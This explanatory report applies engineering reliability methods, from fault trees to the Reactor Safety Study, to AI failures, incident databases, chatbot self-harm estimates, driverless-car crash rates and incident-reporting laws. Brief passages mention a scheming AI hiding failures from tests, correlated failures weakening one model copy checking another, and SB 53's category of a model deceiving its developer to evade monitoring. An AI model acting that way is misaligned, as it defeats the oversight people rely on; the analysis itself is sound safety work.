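Carmakers long used a simpler method that needs no measured rates. A team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

The scores are ordinal, which means they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Doubling the failure rate in the criticality formula doubles the expected number of losses, whereas doubling an occurrence score from 2 to 4 might represent a threefold or a hundredfold increase in frequency.

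*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) showed that multiplying the three scores gives only 120 different products from 1,000 possible combinations, so very different failures end up tied. A hazardous fault that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, but which engineers have a fair chance of catching during design, gets 360 (10 × 9 × 4). A cosmetic fault that is just as common but impossible to catch during design also gets 360 (4 × 9 × 10). *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) had already criticized the duplicate values, and also the product's uneven response to small changes in the scores. Raising one score from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the product if the other two scores are 1, and 100 if they are both 10.

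Wheeler proposed writing the three scores side by side as one code, so that severity decides the order and the other scores only break ties. A reader objected that a failure coded 811 would rank above one coded 799, although the second is almost as severe, far more likely and much harder to detect. The code avoids meaningless multiplication, but it also rules out any trade-off between severity and frequency.

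The car industry has since moved away from the risk priority number. The US industry group's manual, AIAG (2008), suggested that companies not use it as their main measure of risk. AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, then published a joint handbook, announced in AIAG (2019). It replaces the number with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The new rating is based on combinations of the three scores, with the most weight on severity. A team can use it to decide what to fix first, but it still gives no estimate of expected harm to compare with the cost of a fix.

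### Fault trees and two measures of importance

Under the military standard, engineers generally analyze each failure as if it were the only one in the system, with exceptions for backups and for failures nobody would detect. Many serious accidents require several failures at once, and engineers use two kinds of diagram to study them. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the combinations of part failures that could cause it.

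A hypothetical cooling system fails if its only water tank ruptures, or if its main pump and backup pump both fail. When someone needs the system, the tank ruptures with probability 0.0001, the main pump fails with probability 0.01 and the backup fails with probability 0.05. If these failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.0005, and the system fails with probability about 0.0006.

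Engineers can measure the importance of each part in two ways. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the system's failure probability that comes from combinations of failures that include that part. Birnbaum's measure, from the previous section, is how much a small change in the part's failure probability changes the system's.

| Part | Chance of failure | Fussell-Vesely importance | Birnbaum importance |
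|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.0001 | 17% | about 1 |
| Main pump | 0.01 | 83% | 0.05 |
| Backup pump | 0.05 | 83% | 0.01 |

Unlike mode shares, the Fussell-Vesely shares overlap and add up to more than 100%, because the two pumps are involved in the same failures.

By this measure the pumps matter five times as much as the tank. By Birnbaum's measure the tank matters 20 times as much as the main pump, because a ruptured tank always disables the system, while a failed main pump does so only if the backup fails too. One formula links the two:

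Fussell-Vesely importance = part's failure probability × Birnbaum importance / system's failure probability

The right measure depends on the decision. If engineers can halve the failure probability of any one part, they should choose a pump, because that cuts system failures by 42%, compared with 8% for the tank. If they are worried about parts getting worse, they should watch the tank. If poor maintenance added 0.001 to the tank's failure probability, the system's failure probability would nearly triple, whereas the same increase for the main pump would raise it by only 8%. A part can therefore cause few of today's failures and still be the one that most needs protection.

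### When backups fail together

The cooling example assumed that the pumps fail independently. A real backup often shares a manufacturer, a power supply or a maintenance crew with the system it backs up, and a problem with any of these can disable both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to include it. A fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable all the backups at once, and the rest are independent. (This β is unrelated to the one in the criticality formula.) If each of two parts fails with probability q, and the system works as long as either does, then

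P(system fails) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose each of two redundant parts fails with probability 0.001 per demand, and 5% of its failures have a shared cause. The probability that both parts fail from a shared cause is 0.00005, and the probability that both fail independently is about 0.0000009. Shared causes therefore account for 5% of part failures but about 98% of system failures. The system fails about 51 times per million demands, while an engineer who assumed independence would have predicted one failure.

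Halving the common-cause failures would prevent 49% of system failures, while halving the independent failures would prevent only about 1%. Adding a third identical part would prevent less than 2%, because in the model a shared cause disables that part too. Someone who sorted only the part failures would wrongly conclude that common causes hardly matter.

Whether common causes dominate also depends on how reliable the parts are. If each part failed with probability 0.1 instead, common causes would account for only about 36% of system failures. As parts become more reliable, independent double failures become rare much faster than common-cause failures do.

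Nuclear engineers spent years disputing the probability of a failure of this kind. In an emergency, a reactor's shutdown system pushes control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the manufacturer, General Electric, put the chance of this system failing at about one in 400 trillion, while the regulator's staff put it at one in 1,000. Multiplying independent probabilities easily produces numbers as small as General Electric's. For example, if five independent devices each fail once in 1,000 demands, all five will fail on the same demand once in a quadrillion.

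In *Contribution of Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) to Core Melt*, Giachetti attributes much of the difficulty to the uncertain rate of common-cause failures. In 1963, routine tests at the Kahl reactor in Germany found that the relays meant to trigger a shutdown were stuck. The manufacturing process had changed, and the relays' protective coating became sticky in use. At a Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go in fully in 1980. Independent faults would practically never affect that many rods at once.

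### Large pipes and small ones

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until 1975, at first required designers to consider a list of "credible" accidents and show that their plant could withstand each one. It did not ask how often accidents would happen. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes the break of a large cooling pipe as the ultimate accident of this type. Engineers judged which accidents were credible and left out some that were possible, such as a meteor strike.

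General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the list missed small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. The AEC could do little to check this, because early attempts to calculate accident rates had gone badly. In 1965, one estimate based on the few years of operating data available found that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Another, based partly on judgment, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC did not publish either result.

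In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new attempt. About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, published the final version in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400. The team used event trees to trace accidents from their first fault to a melted core, and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail along the way.

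Rasmussen had expected to confirm the common belief that a meltdown had a one-in-a-million chance. The 1974 draft instead put the figure at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times as high. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a meltdown about every 170 years. But the study also estimated that most accidents would do less harm than many people had thought.

It also changed the ranking of causes. Wellock lists small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures among the main contributors to the overall risk. Loss of the plant's outside power supply was another important way for an accident to begin. Large pipe breaks, the focus of much regulation, mattered less than experts had believed.

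A less dramatic fault can cause more meltdowns because it happens more often. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and a small one breaks once in 1,000 years. If emergency cooling fails after one in 100 breaks of either kind, small breaks cause ten times as many meltdowns as large ones. Saul Levine, who ran the study day to day, used its results to argue that some existing rules were too strict and others inadequate.

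Giachetti reports that nuclear companies opposed improvements to the shutdown system because the study had found that shutdown failures were not a major contributor to risk. But a small share of total risk doesn't show that a failure is rare enough to accept, and this share depended on an estimate that regulators disputed. In 1978, NRC staff estimated that shutdown failures with unacceptable consequences would happen about once in 5,000 reactor-years, more than three times the study's estimated rate for meltdowns from all causes.

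### The review and the accident

The study's executive summary compared reactors with airplane crashes, dam failures and meteors. It concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people, and put the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. Critics objected that the summary compared well-measured risks with highly uncertain ones. Congressman Morris Udall asked for a new summary, and the NRC appointed a panel of seven experts led by the physicist Hal Lewis.

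In its 1978 report, as Bartel describes it, the panel praised the study for working out the structure of many accident sequences and for showing how to estimate their risk where data existed. It accepted that transients (disturbances that require a shutdown), small breaks and human errors deserved more attention than regulators had given them. But it found that the study had greatly underestimated the uncertainty in its probabilities. It also criticized the study's treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error, its optimistic assumptions about evacuation, and its restriction to reactors running at full power.

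Lewis told the commissioners in early 1979 that the uncertainties were too large for him to say anything useful about the safety of civilian reactors. That January the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk figures. Newspapers reported that the NRC had disowned the study, although the agency had also said the work contained important insights.

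Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed in the secondary cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then failed to close, so water drained from the reactor as if through a small break in a pipe. The controls indicated that the valve was shut. The remaining water began to boil, steam shook the main coolant pumps, and the operators turned them off. Part of the core melted, but the public received no significant dose of radiation.

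### Whether the ranking held up better than the rates

The Three Mile Island accident combined a routine disturbance, a small loss of coolant and human error, all of which the study had identified as more important than regulators assumed. A single accident is limited but useful evidence. If large pipe breaks caused 90% of meltdowns, the chance that the first one began some other way would be 10%, compared with 90% if they caused 10% of meltdowns. The accident therefore favors the study's ranking by nine to one over the invented alternative in which pipe breaks cause 90%.

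The accident fits the study's rate less well. US reactors had operated for about 200 reactor-years by 1975. If that total had doubled by March 1979, the chance of a meltdown by then would have been about 2% at the study's rate of one in 17,000, and about 33% at a rate of one in 1,000. The true rate may have been higher than the study's, or the accident may have been bad luck. The study had examined only two plants, and Three Mile Island wasn't one of them.

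Later assessments of the rates have been more favorable. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, concluded about 40 years after the study that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He could draw on much more research, including work on fires, earthquakes and human error that the NRC began after the panel's criticism. In 1979 an accident already supported the study's ranking, but the uncertainties in its rates were wide and had been underestimated.

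An error can make a failure rate wrong but leave the ranking of failure modes correct. If the study had underestimated the frequency of every accident sequence by a factor of five, its total would have been five times too low, but each sequence's share of the total would have been correct. If errors affect some sequences more than others, the shares will also be wrong, and the ranking may be. For example, if the estimated failure rate of every part were five times too low, the estimate for a sequence that needs one part to fail would be five times too low, but the estimate for a sequence that needs three independent failures would be 125 times too low.

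Leaving out a cause introduces a different kind of error. If fires caused as many meltdowns as everything in the study combined, all the published shares would be twice their true values. The causes the team examined would still be in the right order, but the list would be missing fires, possibly the largest cause of all.

### Assumptions that fail for AI

The military standard explicitly excludes software. A pump that fails at random has a failure rate per hour, but a programming error causes a failure whenever someone supplies an input that triggers it, so its failure rate depends on how often users do that. Language models' outputs are somewhat random, but their failure rates still depend heavily on what people ask them to do.

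Handbooks are useful because engineers keep using the same kinds of parts, so failures recorded in one machine help predict failures in another. AI developers replace their models within months, so a model may be out of use by the time researchers have recorded enough failures to fill a table, and the new model may fail quite differently. In the OpenAI evaluation mentioned earlier, the rate of one failure mode fell from 48% to 0% between one model and a later one, so mode shares measured on the first would have been a poor guide to the second.

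Criticality analysis also depends on a complete list of failure modes. The values of α for a part add up to 1 only if engineers have listed every way it can fail, and any mode they miss implicitly gets a share of zero. In the 1960s, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the AEC, doubted that probability methods could ensure that analysts had considered every failure mode of a reactor. Bartel's account suggests his doubts were reasonable at the time, since General Electric had struggled to imagine all the paths to an accident. Reactor engineers at least had a fixed design to examine, whereas an AI model's abilities come from training, and its developers may discover some of them only after release.

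Independence is even harder to justify. A developer might use one copy of a model to do a task and another to check the result. The copies have the same training and many of the same weaknesses, so they could share far more of their failures than the 5% in the pump example. If each copy fails on one task in 1,000 and half of those failures are shared, an error gets past both on about one task in 2,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. A checker from another developer would probably share fewer failures, but it might have learned from much of the same text.

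Finally, unlike a relay, an AI system may face attackers who search for inputs that make it fail. Once they find one, they can use it repeatedly, and a failure rate measured before then would be far too low. A scheming AI could also hide its failures from tests. Engineers can still separate rates from shares in a fault tree for an AI system, but they have to estimate many of the numbers without the decades of records they have for pumps.

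## Real-world records: AI incident databases and driverless-car mileage

Engineers can look up how often a relay fails. The nearest equivalents for AI are public incident databases, which volunteers, editors and software compile mostly from the news. Researchers use them to work out which harms are common and which are growing. But the databases include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and they don't record how often AI was used without failing, so researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them alone. For driverless cars, researchers can calculate incidents per mile, because companies know how many miles their cars have driven.

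### How an incident enters a database

The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted to copy aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish their findings, as Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Few AI failures are investigated that way, so the database relies on people to submit existing reports, mainly news articles. Editors then decide whether each report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The articles seldom contain enough technical detail to show a developer what went wrong. In 2023 the editors began to record official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of the incidents added after that had one.

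A small group of people supplies most of the database's material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors have sent one report, while a handful, mainly current or former editors, have sent hundreds.

The database's contents depend partly on what these people choose to look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) says he searched Kosovo's local press for earlier cases after seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election there. Of the 25 political manipulation incidents added to the database from May to July 2026, 14 came from Kosovo. Without them, political manipulation would have made up 8% of that quarter's new incidents instead of 17%. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters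 as measures of how often harms occur. The date an incident was added can also mislead, since the same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the much larger and mostly automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models then label each group as an "incident" if the event has caused harm or a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The hazards dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center into orbit.

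The OECD monitor's software processes news in four-day windows, so an article published a week after an event may become a new entry. Even articles from the same day can be put in separate entries. On 12 September 2026, the monitor gained two entries for what looks like a single event, a call by the heads of AI companies to slow down development.

Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on public reports and human editors. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) that AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires a sudden event that becomes public. AIAAIC is therefore unlikely to include harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking among people who rely on chatbots.

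### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often a use does harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × chance that a harm enters the database

Suppose use of a chatbot triples, each use becomes half as likely to do harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report a harm. Recorded incidents then triple (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each use has become safer.

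Probably only a small share of AI harms enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe the filters a harm must pass: someone must detect it, recognize that AI played a part, keep a record of it and tell a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. If half of all harms passed each of these six filters, only 1 in 64 would enter the database. A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user passes easily, but the harm done by a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain neighborhoods in a country with little press coverage will probably never be recorded.

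Journalists still use raw incident counts as evidence of a trend in harm. In TIME, Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Either growth in AI use or growth in press attention could account for all of that increase.

The OECD also shows incidents as a percentage of all AI news, and this percentage has fallen recently even though incidents have received more coverage. Dividing by the amount of news removes some of the effect of press attention, but it doesn't give a rate of harm, because the number of articles about AI is a poor measure of how many people use it. Comparisons between 2024 and 2025 are also weak because, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the current method dates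 from November 2024 and staff are still applying it to older entries.

### What the published shares are shares of

The OECD monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. The AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1,618 by the end of July. The totals differ mainly because the two databases collect and define cases differently.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three databases. They removed OECD entries where no harm occurred or AI played no part, merged duplicates, and counted each event and its later lawsuits as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of them, and the OECD monitor added the other 6,129. The monitor had about 17,600 entries at the time, so about a third of them added an incident.

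Li and colleagues sorted 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, and found malicious use in 198 and hallucination in 56. An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues examined 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most of the harm was not malicious. These findings can both be correct, because deepfake fraud requires generative AI, while many older systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do harm without anyone intending it.

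Allmendinger and colleagues give a breakdown only for 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 796 of these, a system failed, made an error or came under attack. The sample leaves out OpenAI, which was privately owned and had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents, so the breakdown largely reflects their products.

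The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts cases from the AI Incident Database. An earlier version put the share of intentional harm at 51%.

| Type of incident | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 40% | 499 reported incidents involving generative AI | Li and colleagues |
| System failed, erred or came under attack | 42% | 1,901 reported incidents at companies that file with the SEC | Allmendinger and colleagues |
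| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 18% | 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026 | Atherton |
| Intentional harm | 51% | Incidents in the AI Incident Database, earlier version of the tracker | MIT AI Risk Repository |

Incident databases include only harms that became public, so their counts depend on how often failures are reported as well as how often they occur. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfakes are overrepresented because they make sensational news, and that people conceal their unapproved use of AI at work or university. If journalists reported one in 10 deepfake frauds and one in 1,000 errors in office documents, equal numbers in a database would mean that the errors were 100 times as common as the frauds.

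The shares also depend on how researchers classify the cases. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, Li and colleagues count both the hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each incident only one main failure mode. In one case, a school security system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The paper classifies this as a reliability failure of the AI, although it attributes the severity to the lack of any human check before the police response. Its coders agreed only moderately on which mode to choose, and the paper describes its findings about failure modes as provisional.

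Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment, and less often alongside defects in the model. They conclude that model testing alone cannot anticipate the most commonly reported harms, and call for measures such as age checks. The recommendation may be sensible, but how often each factor appears in incident reports is weak evidence about how much model testing achieves. If developers' tests and filters already stop most harmful outputs, those outputs never lead to incidents, and the incidents that remain will mostly have other causes.

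### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an AI system is becoming more harmful or just more widely used. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the amount of exposure in each of two periods, and compares how fast events and exposure grew.

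The result falls into one of four categories. A risk is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per exposure are rising, and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per exposure rises. The labels describe only the direction of change, so a "mitigating" risk can still do more total harm each year if exposure grows faster than harm per exposure falls.

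Analysts should use direct measurements where they exist and otherwise combine indirect ones. If neither is available, they can ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

Their main example is a question about conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many did the chatbot encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025?

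The incident databases provide a minimum count of cases. The OECD monitor had 8 entries that fully matched the question in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but many were duplicates or general articles about the problem. After the researchers removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

In the AI Incident Database, full matches rose from 2 to 12, and the estimated number of people or conversations behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of this apparent increase in harm came from two entries. One was about OpenAI's own announcement of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms.

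### From 60% to 33% in the chatbot case

Mengesha and colleagues based a better estimate on usage figures. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, around 18% of them in the United States. Its share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60% over the same period. Scaling up to include the other chatbots gives about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

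OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this percentage to every chatbot in both years gives an exposure of about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

OpenAI also graded its models' replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers estimated from its charts that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI introduced newer models. Multiplying these percentages by each month's exposure gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

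| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times as many |
| Distinct cases among them | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | −44% |

Harm per exposure therefore fell by almost half while total harm grew. The fall comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the graded percentages, so an error in the 0.15% figure would change both totals but not the 60% or 33%.

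Those grades have several weaknesses. OpenAI applied them to difficult conversations, and ordinary ones may go better. It published no grades for models before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation. Models tend to behave worse in very long conversations, which feature in many of the reported suicides. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved on the same schedule as ChatGPT. Most of the well-known cases involve teenagers. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, is popular with them, and the averages could hide a worsening problem there.

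Annual totals show harm growing, but they also hide a sharp fall between July and December 2025. The same inputs give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and only about 29,000 in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such a reversal.

### What the 58.6% means

To allow for uncertainty, the researchers assumed that the true harm in each year was probably between half and double their estimate, and the true exposure within a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The published weights are 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

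With these ranges, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays roughly flat in the rest. To penalize disagreement among the draws, the method subtracts the 14% from the 82%. It divides the resulting 68% or so between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to how often each occurred, and assigns everything else to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is the "mitigating" share after this penalty, not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

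The width of the ranges is a rough judgment. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, even though the harm estimate is a multiple of the exposure estimate. If the number of users were 30% too high, both estimates would be 30% too high and their ratio would not change. Independent draws therefore add uncertainty to the ratio that this shared error does not cause. The graded percentages are a more serious source of doubt. Harm per exposure would have risen only if the average harmful share in 2025 were above 60% instead of 33%, assuming the 2024 figure is right.

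The approach fails more often for deliberate harm, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Americans filed about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud with the Federal Bureau of Investigation in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake advertisement and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues don't classify the trend in these scams, although they suspect attempts grew faster than losses.

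The count of successful attacks can depend on who supplies the data. In annual reports by the telecommunications company Verizon, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall at large firms mostly to noise and to changes in which organizations contributed records.

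### How other fields manage without exposure data

Epidemiologists have long had to work with lists of deaths that don't include the number of people at risk. A trade union's records might show what its members died of, but not how many members it had at each age. Researchers can then calculate a *proportionate mortality ratio*:

proportionate mortality ratio = share of the group's deaths from a cause / share of the general population's deaths from that cause

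Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 people in the general population die each year, 60 of them from lung cancer. In a certain trade, only 600 per 100,000 die, 54 of them from lung cancer. Lung cancer causes 9% of deaths in the trade and 6% in the population, so its share is 1.5 times as high in the trade. But the workers are 10% less likely to die of lung cancer. Its share is higher because their death rate from other causes is lower by a larger margin. Low death rates are common among workers because people with serious illnesses often cannot hold a job.

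Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients but often don't know how many people took the drug. One measure they use is the *reporting odds ratio*:

reporting odds ratio = (reports of the reaction / reports of other reactions, for this drug) / (reports of the reaction / reports of other reactions, for all other drugs)

This ratio removes some of the distortions in raw counts. The number of people who take the drug affects its reports of every reaction equally, so it cancels out of the first fraction. If doctors report a dramatic reaction ten times as readily as a mild one for every drug, that factor appears in both fractions and cancels too. Publicity linking a particular drug to a reaction can still distort the ratio. After news stories link a drug to strokes, for example, doctors may report strokes among its users more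 readily than strokes among other patients.

The same calculation would work for AI incidents. Suppose a database has 50 incidents involving one chatbot, 10 of them about self-harm, and 950 involving other systems, 38 of them about self-harm. The ratio is (10/40) / (38/912) = 6, which is a good reason to investigate. Suppose the developer then fixes the chatbot's other problems, and a year later it has 10 incidents about self-harm and 10 about everything else. If the other systems' incidents stay the same, the ratio rises to 24, although the chatbot has as many self-harm incidents as before.

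Most published breakdowns of AI incidents pool many kinds of systems, so their shares, unlike this ratio, depend on how much each system is used. Exposure cancels out of a share only when all the incidents come from the same product. If use of image generators grows much faster than use of driver-assistance software, deepfakes will make up a larger share of AI incidents even if neither product changes.

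In the current version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, the share of incidents attributed to AI systems' lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation has risen since 2022. This decline doesn't show that AI has become more reliable, because other kinds of incident may have grown faster. If capability failures went from 40 incidents out of 100 to 80 out of 400, their share would halve even though their number doubled. Tools that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of the incidents, so the spread of these tools could explain much of the shift.

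### Driverless cars

Companies that operate driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These include crashes that set off an airbag, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, put someone in the hospital or cause a specified amount of property damage. NHTSA recorded 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most damaged property but injured no one.

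Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reported crashes almost doubled, but by those estimates the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91% for driverless cars, compared with 58.6% for the chatbots, mainly because the crash reports are far more reliable than estimates of harmful conversations.

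The mileage is still partly an estimate. The industry's trade association had published figures only up to May 2025, so the researchers scaled up from the mileage of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. They estimated Waymo's share of all driverless miles by averaging its share of miles in the trade association's figures, 49%, and its share of crash reports, 68%. The share of crash reports equals the share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other companies' driverless cars. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49% alone, and about 7.5 using 68% alone. Both are below the 2024 rate, so it is fairly certain that the rate fell, but unclear by how much.

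Judging whether the cars are safer than human drivers requires comparing their crash rates with human ones, not just tracking them over time. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, made this comparison in a peer-reviewed study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, up to the end of January 2025. They sorted crashes into 11 types and compared the rate of each with a human benchmark for the same areas and similar roads.

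The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of such crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Its rate of intersection crashes that set off an airbag was 91% lower. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and no type of crash was significantly more frequent.

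Rates for each crash type make it clear what a change in the shares means. If driverless cars cut intersection crashes by 96% and all others by 70%, the other types would make up a larger share of crashes, as systematic failures did when the hypothetical system improved from 100 failures to 12. A journalist who saw only the driverless crashes might conclude that the cars have a special problem with, say, rear-end collisions, even though those would also be much rarer.

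The human benchmarks are open to several objections. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, whereas Waymo has to report small ones. Researchers can adjust the human rate upward, but they have to estimate by how much. The choice of streets matters too, because taxis spend more time in busy districts than the average car does. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or exhausted, and old cars without modern safety features. That average is a reasonable benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a sober person with a new car would need a stricter one when deciding whether to take a robotaxi. Waymo also supplied the analysis and the mileage, although the crash reports are public.

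Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison over 56.7 million miles. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would lead to about 0.7 deaths, with an even chance of none. A company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were less deadly than average. The statistics are therefore strongest for common, moderately serious crashes.

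Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a crash. From May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database added reports that Waymo cars obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and entered closed construction zones on freeways. A news database can reveal a failure mode that nobody had thought to count. Regulators can then calculate its rate from the mileage if they require companies to report every case.

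### What the law requires companies to report

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

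The reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, and a code of practice sets similar duties for general-purpose models. A provider could use this monitoring to calculate harm per use, since it knows how much people use its product. But neither document specifies how to analyze the data, and the public might not see the result.

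California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies only to developers of the most powerful AI models. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The term covers injuries or deaths that result from loss of control over a model, or from theft or alteration of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

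This last category is close to scheming, and it includes cases where nobody was hurt. But developers can report only the deception they discover. If reports rose from one a year to five, the cause might be more deceptive models, better monitoring, or much heavier use of the models.

A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. It need not include how many tasks the model had performed. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, covers only a handful of developers. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

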